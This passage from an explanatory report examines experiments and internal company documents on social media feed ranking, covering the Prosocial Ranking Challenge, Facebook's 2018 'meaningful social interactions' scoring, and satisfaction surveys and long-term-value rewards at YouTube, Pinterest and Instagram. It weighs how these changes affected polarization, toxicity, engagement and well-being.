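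Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer experiment. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to the usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. All five favoured content that the researchers hoped would inform people or ease political hostility:

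- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
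- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets with varied political leanings.

The table shows effects relative to the usual feeds. The experience score combines people's answers about whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been negatively affected by something, or seen content that was bad for the world.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Well-being (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
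|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.013 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 | −0.38 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 | – | – |

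Polarization fell slightly overall. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, which averaged about 40 points out of 100, shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this to two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization. The change is significant only at the 10% level, though the change in the broader polarization index is significant at the usual 5% level. General trust in other people also rose a little. The experiment found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

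Reported experience got worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News produced the largest falls in both polarization and reported experience, so people don't necessarily prefer a feed that improves their view of their opponents. Political news can be unpleasant to read, and these two feeds added posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests a simpler possible explanation, that the team hadn't refined its rankings by testing them on users, as a company normally would before launching a feed.

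Stray and colleagues report overall changes in use of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These figures almost exactly match the separate results for the two bridging feeds combined, so they seem to cover only those two feeds, not all five. A simple average across the five gives about −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13 minutes. The increase on X still shows that a less divisive feed doesn't have to reduce use, but it was measured only on desktop computers, and some of the extra minutes may have replaced time on a phone.

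Both experiments left engagement optimization in place. The extensions started with posts that the platforms had already selected by their usual methods, then reordered them or replaced a fraction of them. The results therefore show the effect of modifying an engagement-ranked feed, which may be smaller than the effect of a feed built for another purpose from the start.

### Toxic posts and the people who write them

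In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues tested removing posts altogether. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube and hid toxic posts and comments from a random group for six weeks. Their software hid anything it predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers reports in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms and time on Facebook fell by about 9%. Users made up for some of this by spending more time elsewhere, including on Reddit.

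In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, the researchers asked whether people wanted the toxic posts they engaged with. People shown more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. Toxicity had mixed effects on that price, and some toxic posts left people worse off by this measure. This is direct evidence that posts can attract more engagement while being worth less to the people who read them, although it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

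The platforms' algorithms kept sending the same amount of toxic content to people who could no longer see it. On these platforms, at least, six weeks without the chance to click on toxic posts wasn't enough to make the algorithms send fewer of them.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers running a trial there could control the whole ranking. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third limited the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election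 and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

After the election, users of the feed that limited extreme accounts said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter users didn't prefer the political tweets the platform's algorithm selected. But people can enjoy a platform more without being happier in general, and Bluesky's users lean left.

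It is also unclear how far the third feed judged posts by their content. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says that the feed only reduced the influence of overamplified accounts, without moderating content. Northwestern's other account says that the feed also lowered the probability of toxic posts. If it did, the fall in toxicity was partly built into the design. Otherwise the result is more interesting, because a platform could then become much less hostile without anyone deciding which opinions are acceptable.

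### Could these experiments have missed a large effect on well-being?

Changing the feed clearly changes what people see, and on X it changed some political attitudes. Its measured effect on well-being is close to zero. The true effect might be larger, for four main reasons.

The extension Stray and colleagues used could change feeds only on desktop computers, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. Just over half of participants reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. For someone at 90 minutes, the extension affected about 9% of use. The well-being result allows a benefit of at most about 0.034 SD. If benefits grow in proportion to the share of use that changes, changing all of it could bring up to 0.36 SD. Recruitment required at least 30% of a participant's social media use to be on a desktop, and a more cautious calculation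 using that share gives an upper limit of 0.11 SD. The best estimate remains about zero at either scale, but the desktop restriction alone could hide an effect larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook. Participants in the X experiment switched tabs themselves, without an extension, so that study didn't have this problem.

Short exposure is a less convincing explanation. Adults who left Facebook felt slightly better within weeks, so a similar effect of ranking on mood should have had time to appear in most of these trials. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had used their new feeds for at least three months by the final survey, and Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people usually adjust to a new algorithm in about that time. Even a six-month trial could miss slow damage, such as friendships that fade over several years or a teenager who never takes up a hobby.

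Earlier exposure to the ranked feed hid an effect on political attitudes, and it could also hide one on well-being. Seven weeks on a chronological feed may not be enough to undo what years of ranking did to someone's habits and the accounts they follow. The test that switched the ranking on partly addresses this problem and found no clear harm, but its upper limit of 0.10 SD isn't very reassuring. Its participants may also have used the ranked feed in earlier years, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to a feed when they first open an account.

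The most serious limitation is that each experiment changed the feeds of a small number of people, while their friends and the authors they read carried on as before. Suppose 15% of the posts in a ranked feed are provocations, compared with 10% in a chronological feed. An experiment would measure the effect of that five-point difference. But authors write some of those provocations because the ranking rewards them. If nobody used the ranking, they might write fewer, and the share in the chronological feed might fall to 4%. The full difference would then be eleven points, and the experiment would miss more than half of it, even if it ran for longer and covered more devices.

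Some evidence supports such indirect effects. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people, their own posts became less toxic. In the Bluesky trial, by contrast, the engagement feed didn't significantly change how people posted, liked or shared. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would make political debate on a network less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly among the prominent accounts they already follow. Studies that measure each person's attitudes separately would miss this change. The estimate comes from a counterfactual analysis, and nobody has tested it by changing a whole network.

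Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, since journalists and politicians would have a reason to write less divisive posts. This is plausible, but people who post adapt to any ranking, and not always in the ways its designers hope. For example, a chronological feed rewards people who post constantly, and a feed that favours compassion and personal stories rewards people who can fake them. Changing everyone's feed could therefore have a much larger effect than these experiments found, or an effect in the other direction. Researchers can find out only when a platform changes the ranking for whole communities at once.

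## What happened when Facebook set out to make its feed time well spent?

In January 2018 Facebook announced a new feed ranking for its more than two billion users, saying it was for their well-being. The slogan, "time well spent," came from Tristan Harris, a critic of the industry. In 2013, while a designer at Google, Harris made a presentation there about how notifications and endlessly scrolling pages distract people. It spread through the company, and he later founded a movement called Time Well Spent, as Quartz's *Technology’s “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* recounts.

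Joe Edelman, who worked on the idea with Harris, says in *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)*, an open letter from January 2018, that he coined the phrase "time well spent". He had earlier worked at Couchsurfing, a site where travellers find people to host them for free. In *Want to learn this is a social environment?* he recalls that Couchsurfing tried to maximize the meaningful time its users spent with each other. His Alignment Forum profile describes Time Well Spent as a family of metrics based on surveys, so the idea originally involved asking people.

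### The announcement and its research

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the new ranking on 11 January 2018. He wrote that public content was crowding out personal moments, and that he expected the change to lead people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it (BusinessLIVE's *Facebook making major changes to shift from news back to friends* (2018)). He ended by promising to help make Facebook "time well spent", according to CMSWire.

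Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. It would also favour posts by friends and family over posts by publishers and businesses, and keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

The scientific case rested on a distinction between active and passive use, which Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out for Facebook a month earlier in *Hard Questions*. In one experiment they cite, researchers randomly chose some students to read Facebook for ten minutes and had others post or chat with friends there instead. By that evening, the readers felt worse than the others. In a study by Burke's team and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts on their profile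 pages reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were larger when they were talking to close friends.

This research supports a narrower goal than "more interaction". According to Ginsberg and Burke, people had to interact one-on-one to benefit, and broadcasting updates wasn't enough. They also cite a survey in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, even though liking is a form of active use. None of the studies they describe tested whether arguing with strangers under a news story is good for people. A later survey of Dutch teenagers also weakened the case against passive use, since they felt better after scrolling far more often than they felt worse.

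### A decline in comments

Facebook also wanted more interaction because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Original posts, such as a few lines and a photograph when somebody's dog dies, had been declining for years, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had never really worked out the cause, though they concluded that the spread of video and other professional content was probably part of it. This account comes from *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz. It describes internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress and American regulators in 2021.

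The announcement left out this decline. It did present the expected fall in time spent as a loss for the company. Soon afterwards, Zuckerberg reported that changes to Facebook had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, according to Nieman Lab, or a minute and a half for each of its two billion monthly users. According to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), he also said that time people spend interacting in the feed is more profitable than time they spend passively watching or reading. Concern for users and concern for the business were both reasons to encourage comments, so the documents don't show which mattered more.

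### Turning meaning into points

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, by Metz for CNN, describes how staff built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

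The staff also used experiments in which Facebook gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. From these they predicted how many more posts a person would write after getting each kind of feedback. The points for a comment therefore partly reflect how well comments keep people posting, which is useful to know if people are posting less but doesn't measure their well-being. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

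The scale for the first half of 2018 gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the total according to how close the people were, using 0.5 if their only connection was belonging to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. Metz reports 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for some replies and 5 for others.

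Facebook's feed favoured posts predicted to produce more MSI, and managers judged proposed changes to the feed by whether they raised or lowered MSI.

Suppose the woman on the train has a friend who posts that she has passed her nursing exams. The same morning, a local page posts that people who park on the pavement should lose their licences, and strangers argue about it. The table shows the scores for the responses to both posts. The numbers of responses are invented, and friends' interactions count in full.

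| Response | Points each | Exams: number | Exams: points | Parking: number | Parking: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 | 120 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | | | 210 | | 1,035 |
| Closeness multiplier | | | × 1 | | × 0.3 |
| **MSI** | | | **210** | | **310.5** |

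The parking post wins even though Facebook discounts its points by 70%. A long comment from one stranger to another is still worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. The discount would have put the exam post ahead if the parking post had drawn 18 long comments instead of 30. But an argument can easily produce another dozen comments, while congratulations usually run out. Congratulations also tend to be short. "So happy for you" has four words, too few to count as significant, while "You should be ashamed of yourself" is long enough at six.

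The algorithm's treatment of reshares widened the gap. One part of the algorithm, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were also likely to comment on it or share it. Personal news, such as a friend's exam result, is rarely reshared that far, so it got less of this boost.

### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked at first as a way of reviving interaction. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests run in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 research note according to which MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018. Both accounts could be right if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, but it is unclear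 how much time the company gave up.

The evidence also supported part of the well-being case. According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. Ranking close friends' posts higher therefore probably gave people more of something they valued. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed the benefit of seeing more from friends. This is their judgment, as they report no measurement that compares the two effects.

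Facebook soon scaled back MSI in some places. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where they mixed MSI with more video. The company had justified the redesign with evidence that passively watching video was bad for people, but it brought video back where it was losing users because of the redesign.

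The most serious complaints were about public content. Researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that autumn to say that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

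Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked the pattern in November 2018 and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and a provocative article may attract both clicks and angry comments without the comments causing the clicks. Publishers would have the same reason to be provocative either way.

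Political parties made similar complaints. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team said it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar accounts from Taiwan and India. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and nobody appears to have checked the Polish figure against the posts. But the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and their account is consistent with how the feed awarded points to posts.

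Data from outside the company is harder to interpret. The tracking firm NewsWhip found that engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017, and that "angry" was the top reaction to political content. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) cautions that such content might have risen anyway. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public political pages in Spain over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed.

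### Proposals to change the ranking

Members of Facebook's "integrity" team, which worked to improve the quality of content, proposed several fixes. In April 2019, one data scientist suggested that Facebook reduce how often posts reached people who neither knew nor followed the original author. Others focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for political and health content cut the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

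Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other subjects. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier as a means of making users better off, but now staff who proposed ways to reduce false and divisive content had to show that their changes wouldn't lower it.

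Demoting bad posts was a weaker remedy, and it could fail when a post's ranking score was very high. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, reports that Facebook demoted posts by cutting their scores, for example in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high would put a post at the top of anyone's feed. This is evidence that a real feed can produce the extreme scores that theorists worry about when errors are heavy-tailed. It doesn't show how often such scores overstated a post's value, although staff were alarmed to find that demotions of harmful political posts weren't working.

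### The price of an angry face

The longest argument was over the "angry" emoji. In 2017, Facebook had given each of the five emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, because it believed that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response. A staff member warned early on that this could favour controversial posts. Zuckerberg publicly encouraged users to press "angry" to show they disliked a post, which would have led the algorithm to show them more like it.

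Facebook reduced the weight of all reactions to four in 2018. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic political posts, low-quality news and health misinformation. Staff proposed giving "angry" less weight than other reactions, but managers dropped the plan because they were reluctant to rank one emotion below another. Some employees had argued that anger is a basic human emotion, and that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that provoke it.

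Further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half times that of a like, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. The choice of zero was partly about public relations. Metz quotes a document in which staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

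According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook's data scientists found that after the change, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. The company had debated whether to make the change for more than a year.

The usage figures help explain why. A 2020 document put weekly use at 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At the original weights, "angry" would have supplied about 2% of their combined points. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's headline because "love" had the same weight and people used it 25 to 30 times as often. This is a fair correction to the idea that anger drove Facebook's feed as a whole. But a response that is rare across all posts can still determine how widely the few that attract it are shown, which is why removing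 2% of the points could visibly reduce misinformation.

The change to the reaction weights is better evidence of cause than the complaints from publishers and parties, because Facebook changed a setting and then looked at what people saw. But it changed other settings in the same round. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been weighted 15 times as heavily as a like. The published accounts don't describe how the data scientists separated the effects of these changes or how large the effects were.

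### Facebook's defence

Facebook defended the change in a statement quoted in FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. A spokesperson said the aim was to favour posts that inspire conversations between family and friends. The spokesperson also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that research shows meaningful engagement with friends and family on the platform is better for people's well-being than the alternative.

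The point about history is correct, and later experiments support it, since rearranging people's feeds barely changed polarization. But Facebook's own staff had made a narrower accusation. They wrote that the ranking rewarded outrage and was making publishers and parties behave worse, which could be true even if American politics had been growing more bitter since the 1970s. The point about well-being relies on research about friends. It would be a good defence of a feed that counted only conversations between friends, but MSI also rewarded quarrels between strangers.

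Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president in charge of ranking, came closer to admitting the problem. He told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage. This is close to Goodhart's law and is reasonable, but the team's proposals could be vetoed to protect the metric being exploited.

### What the documents leave out

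Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* interviews a former integrity worker who thought reporters were taking many of the leaked documents too seriously. Most were posts and comment threads on Facebook's internal network, where anyone could comment on anything, often knowing little about the decision being discussed. Because the names and job titles are blacked out, readers can't easily tell an expert's analysis from a casual remark. This is a good reason to give less weight to colourful quotations, such as the employee who wrote that Facebook had polarized their mother. It matters less for test results and for Stepanov's account of a meeting she attended.

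No published experiment measured users' well-being with and without the new ranking. Facebook could have run one by keeping a random group on the old ranking for a year and asking both groups how they felt. It may have collected some of the necessary data from a holdout, a group of users whom a company leaves out of a change for comparison. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin made public an internal file titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. They describe the research as covering users' overall response to a change in mid-2018, so it may address approval more than mood.

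The large experiments that paid people to leave Facebook took place in late 2018 and in 2020, after the redesign, and suggest that adults still felt slightly better without Facebook. There is no comparable experiment from 2017, so nobody can tell whether the redesign made that difference larger or smaller.

### A new name for counting behaviour

Zuckerberg's stated goal was better than the one it replaced. Research available then and now suggests that a feed that helped people keep up with close friends would be worth having. But Facebook's software can't observe whether a conversation is meaningful, so the staff used things it can observe, such as whether a comment had at least five words. They consulted tens of thousands of people when deciding how much each kind of interaction would count, but the software then optimized for those interactions whether or not they had any of the meaning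 those people had in mind. In a letter written days after the announcement, Edelman had asked whether Facebook could find a way to tell more meaningful conversations from less meaningful ones, which a word count does only very roughly.

*Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile*, a report on testimony in the American government's antitrust case against Meta, describes a later experiment in which a change to Facebook led people to share more original content to their feeds. This was one of the aims of the 2018 redesign, yet the "meaningful social interaction" score fell, and people spent less time on the app and opened it less often. The public account is brief because the presentation is redacted, and the lower score might have reflected a real loss of conversation. But a manager who trusted the metric would have had to count more sharing among friends as a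 step backwards.

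## Did other redesigns for user well-being work better?

In its 2018 redesign, Facebook tried to infer from users' behaviour which conversations were meaningful. Other companies have asked users what they thought of particular posts, then ranked posts by the answers they predicted users would give. Some changed features around the feed, such as like counts and notifications, or let users adjust the feed. Several of these redesigns showed people posts they rated more highly or kept them coming back, but no public results show that users' lives improved.

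### Ranking by what users would say

YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", according to Fortune (2019). Two of its engineers told Arab News that they wanted to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never answer, so the company trained a model to predict their ratings. It checks the predictions against real ratings that were left out of the training.

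Suppose the woman on the train would watch a video about a celebrity quarrel for 20 minutes or one about pruning roses for 6. Ranking by watch time would put the quarrel first. If the model predicts a 20% chance of a high rating for the quarrel and an 80% chance for the roses, the expected valued watch time is 4 minutes for the quarrel and 4.8 for the roses, so the roses rank slightly higher. If she would watch the quarrel for 30 minutes, however, its expected valued watch time would be 6 minutes and it would rank first, because the measure depends on minutes watched as well as approval.

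YouTube describes this method but doesn't report how much it changed viewers' ratings. The company also doesn't rely on satisfaction alone. It demotes videos claiming the Earth is flat, for example, even though it notes that some people may be very satisfied with them. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

Very few people answer such questions. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond less than 2% of the time (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once every three months. In ordinary training, clicks and watch times would outweigh so few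 answers, so Li and colleagues gave the answers their own part of the model. They report that satisfaction rose in A/B tests.

A company can use surveys to choose the weights in its ranking score, or it can predict people's survey answers and add those predictions to the score alongside predicted likes and replies. Facebook has done both. Facebook (2021) wrote that it surveyed people to make sure the values in its formula reflected what they said was important to them. In 2019, it began asking "Is this post worth your time?", as Gupta (2021) recounts in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Facebook also combined surveys with hides and reports to predict which posts people wouldn't want, according to a 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019).

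For 15 days in 2020, Facebook tested ranking political posts using predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This result comes from internal documents cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms. People apparently engage with a lot of misinformation that they wouldn't call worth their time.

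Meta (2026) gives fuller results for Reels, Facebook's short videos. The company asked randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests, from 1 to 5. Viewers agreed with only 48% of the "good match" labels assigned by its old rules. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63%. Meta then modestly boosted videos with a high predicted match and demoted those with a low one. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention improved too, but gives no figure.

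These are good results by industry standards, and they show again that respecting stated preferences needn't reduce engagement. But Meta judged the new ranking partly by the same question it had trained the model to predict. That question also asked only about interests, and people who can't stop watching could truthfully say that the videos match their interests very well, even if they wish they hadn't watched them.

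The wording of survey questions makes a large difference. Staff at the workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and most answers on five-point scales are fours and fives. YouTube once offered viewers a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", presumably to spread the answers out. Companies can also search for a question whose answers justify a demotion they already wanted. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a way to make a controversial change look legitimate, so survey results are weaker evidence when the company has tried many questions.

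Predicting users' answers adds more error. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, selecting posts with even such a weak predictor yields noticeably better ones, but it would work less well if the largest errors were concentrated among the highest predictions.

### What Pinterest means by long-term value

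Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, but a test that short can favour posts that make people use the product less in the long run. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, they were viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had recovered and risen by the third month. Results like these give companies a commercial reason to aim for "long-term value".

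Pinterest has publicly promoted signals other than engagement. It helped create a field guide for platforms that covers how to tune a feed for emotional well-being, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. But when Pinterest's engineers set out to optimize "long-term user value", they defined it by users' later behaviour (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*).

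The engineers started with people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks. They counted a person as a success if they used it on at least three days a week for the next two weeks, and about 4% did. Someone who had deliberately cut back and then relapsed would also count as a success.

The engineers next looked for behaviour that came just before such a change. Saving pins and following one pin to related ones were good signs. Glancing at many different subjects was a bad sign once they adjusted for how much each person had seen, though it had looked like a good one before the adjustment. Longer sessions tended to precede a quicker return, but the engineers acknowledge that this is a correlation.

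Retention takes weeks to observe, so Pinterest trains its ranking on rewards it can calculate within a session. The main one adds up what the user does after opening a recommended pin:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the value of one later action. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values, while opening another pin or leaving the app has a value of zero. The discount γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of actions further from the original pin.

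Suppose the woman opens a photograph of a garden, then saves a related picture, looks at another and downloads a third. If a save and a download are each worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The reward would be zero if she admired the photograph, closed the app and went to work in her own garden.

Pinterest also penalizes pins that people open and quickly abandon. Its engineers first set the cutoff at one second for everybody. Home feed results improved overall, but less regular users began returning less often, so the engineers lowered the cutoff for those users to half a second. Pinterest also rewards pins that interest someone in a subject new to them.

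The experiments had small, positive results. Rewarding deeper sessions increased time spent by 0.10%, weekly users by about 0.1%, and "successful sessions" by 0.36%, meaning sessions in which the user does at least one thing such as searching, saving a pin or opening one. The revised penalty increased time spent by 0.35% and reduced unsuccessful sessions by 0.40%, and people hid and reported fewer pins.

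The new ranking is arguably better than one that predicts only the next click, since saving a picture is a more deliberate act than pausing on one, and people who hide fewer pins are probably seeing fewer they dislike. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask users whether they were glad of the extra time or felt any better. Optimizing for the next month instead of the next click fixes the errors that make people leave, but not the ones that make them stay longer than they would like.

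### Like counts, notifications and reminders

Instagram tried hiding the number of likes on posts, which might stop people from comparing their popularity with others'. Cunningham and colleagues report that an internal study found this reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. If 200 in every 1,000 users had reported such comparisons before the change, 196 would have done so afterwards. Users can still compare faces, holidays and numbers of followers without seeing likes.

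Notifications are easier to cut without a commercial loss, because many of them don't change what users do. Suppose one user opens Instagram every morning regardless, and another opens it only when a friend has posted. A system that picks notifications by their chance of a click will send plenty to both. Instagram adopted a system that instead picks them by how much they change behaviour, which would leave the first user alone. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

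A later change, which reduced repetitive notifications, also cut the daily number while a higher share of them drew clicks (Meta (2025)). That share can rise without any additional clicks. If a company sends ten notifications and gets one click, then drops five that nobody would have opened, the click rate doubles. Most people would presumably welcome fewer notifications. But Meta supports its claim of a better experience with engagement and click rates, which don't measure whether people were calmer or slept better.

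Instagram's "Take a Break", launched in 2021, requires more of the user. It shows a message suggesting a pause once a session has lasted a set time. Teenagers originally had to switch it on, and few did. An internal document shown at a 2026 trial over the safety of Meta's apps put use at 1.8% of teenagers at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team, testified that about 0.2% of weekly teenage users took up its tools against excessive use, and his team found that fewer than 0.165% switched on the reminder and then took the break (The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*). The figures probably differ because they come from different dates or use different definitions.

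Mosseri had written in 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. Both claims can be true, because if 19 of every 1,000 teenagers turn the reminder on and 18 keep it on, about 95% of those who set it have kept it, but only 1.8% of all teenagers are using it. Parents who saw only the 90% figure could not have known how few teenagers used the reminder.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Mosseri's explanation at the trial was "Most teens didn't want it". That is surely part of the reason, since few people enjoy being told to stop. But the adults in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment cut their use when researchers offered them optional time limits. Adults who join a study of phone use may want limits more than teenagers do. Still, the contrast suggests that more people would choose limits if companies actively offered them.

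The reminder has other weaknesses. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who testified for the states suing the company, pointed out that users could snooze it. While questioning Volichenko, Meta's lawyer brought out that someone who opens Instagram many times a day for a few minutes at a time would never trigger it. Mosseri said the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

### Controls over the feed

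Pinterest has a "home feed tuner" in its settings menu where people can turn topics on and off, and it lets them hide individual pins and say why (Pinterest's *New ways to control the ideas you see in your home feed*). YouTube lets viewers delete their watch history, which nearly resets the feed. Twitter let people opt out of its ranking altogether, and Bluesky lets users choose feeds built by outsiders.

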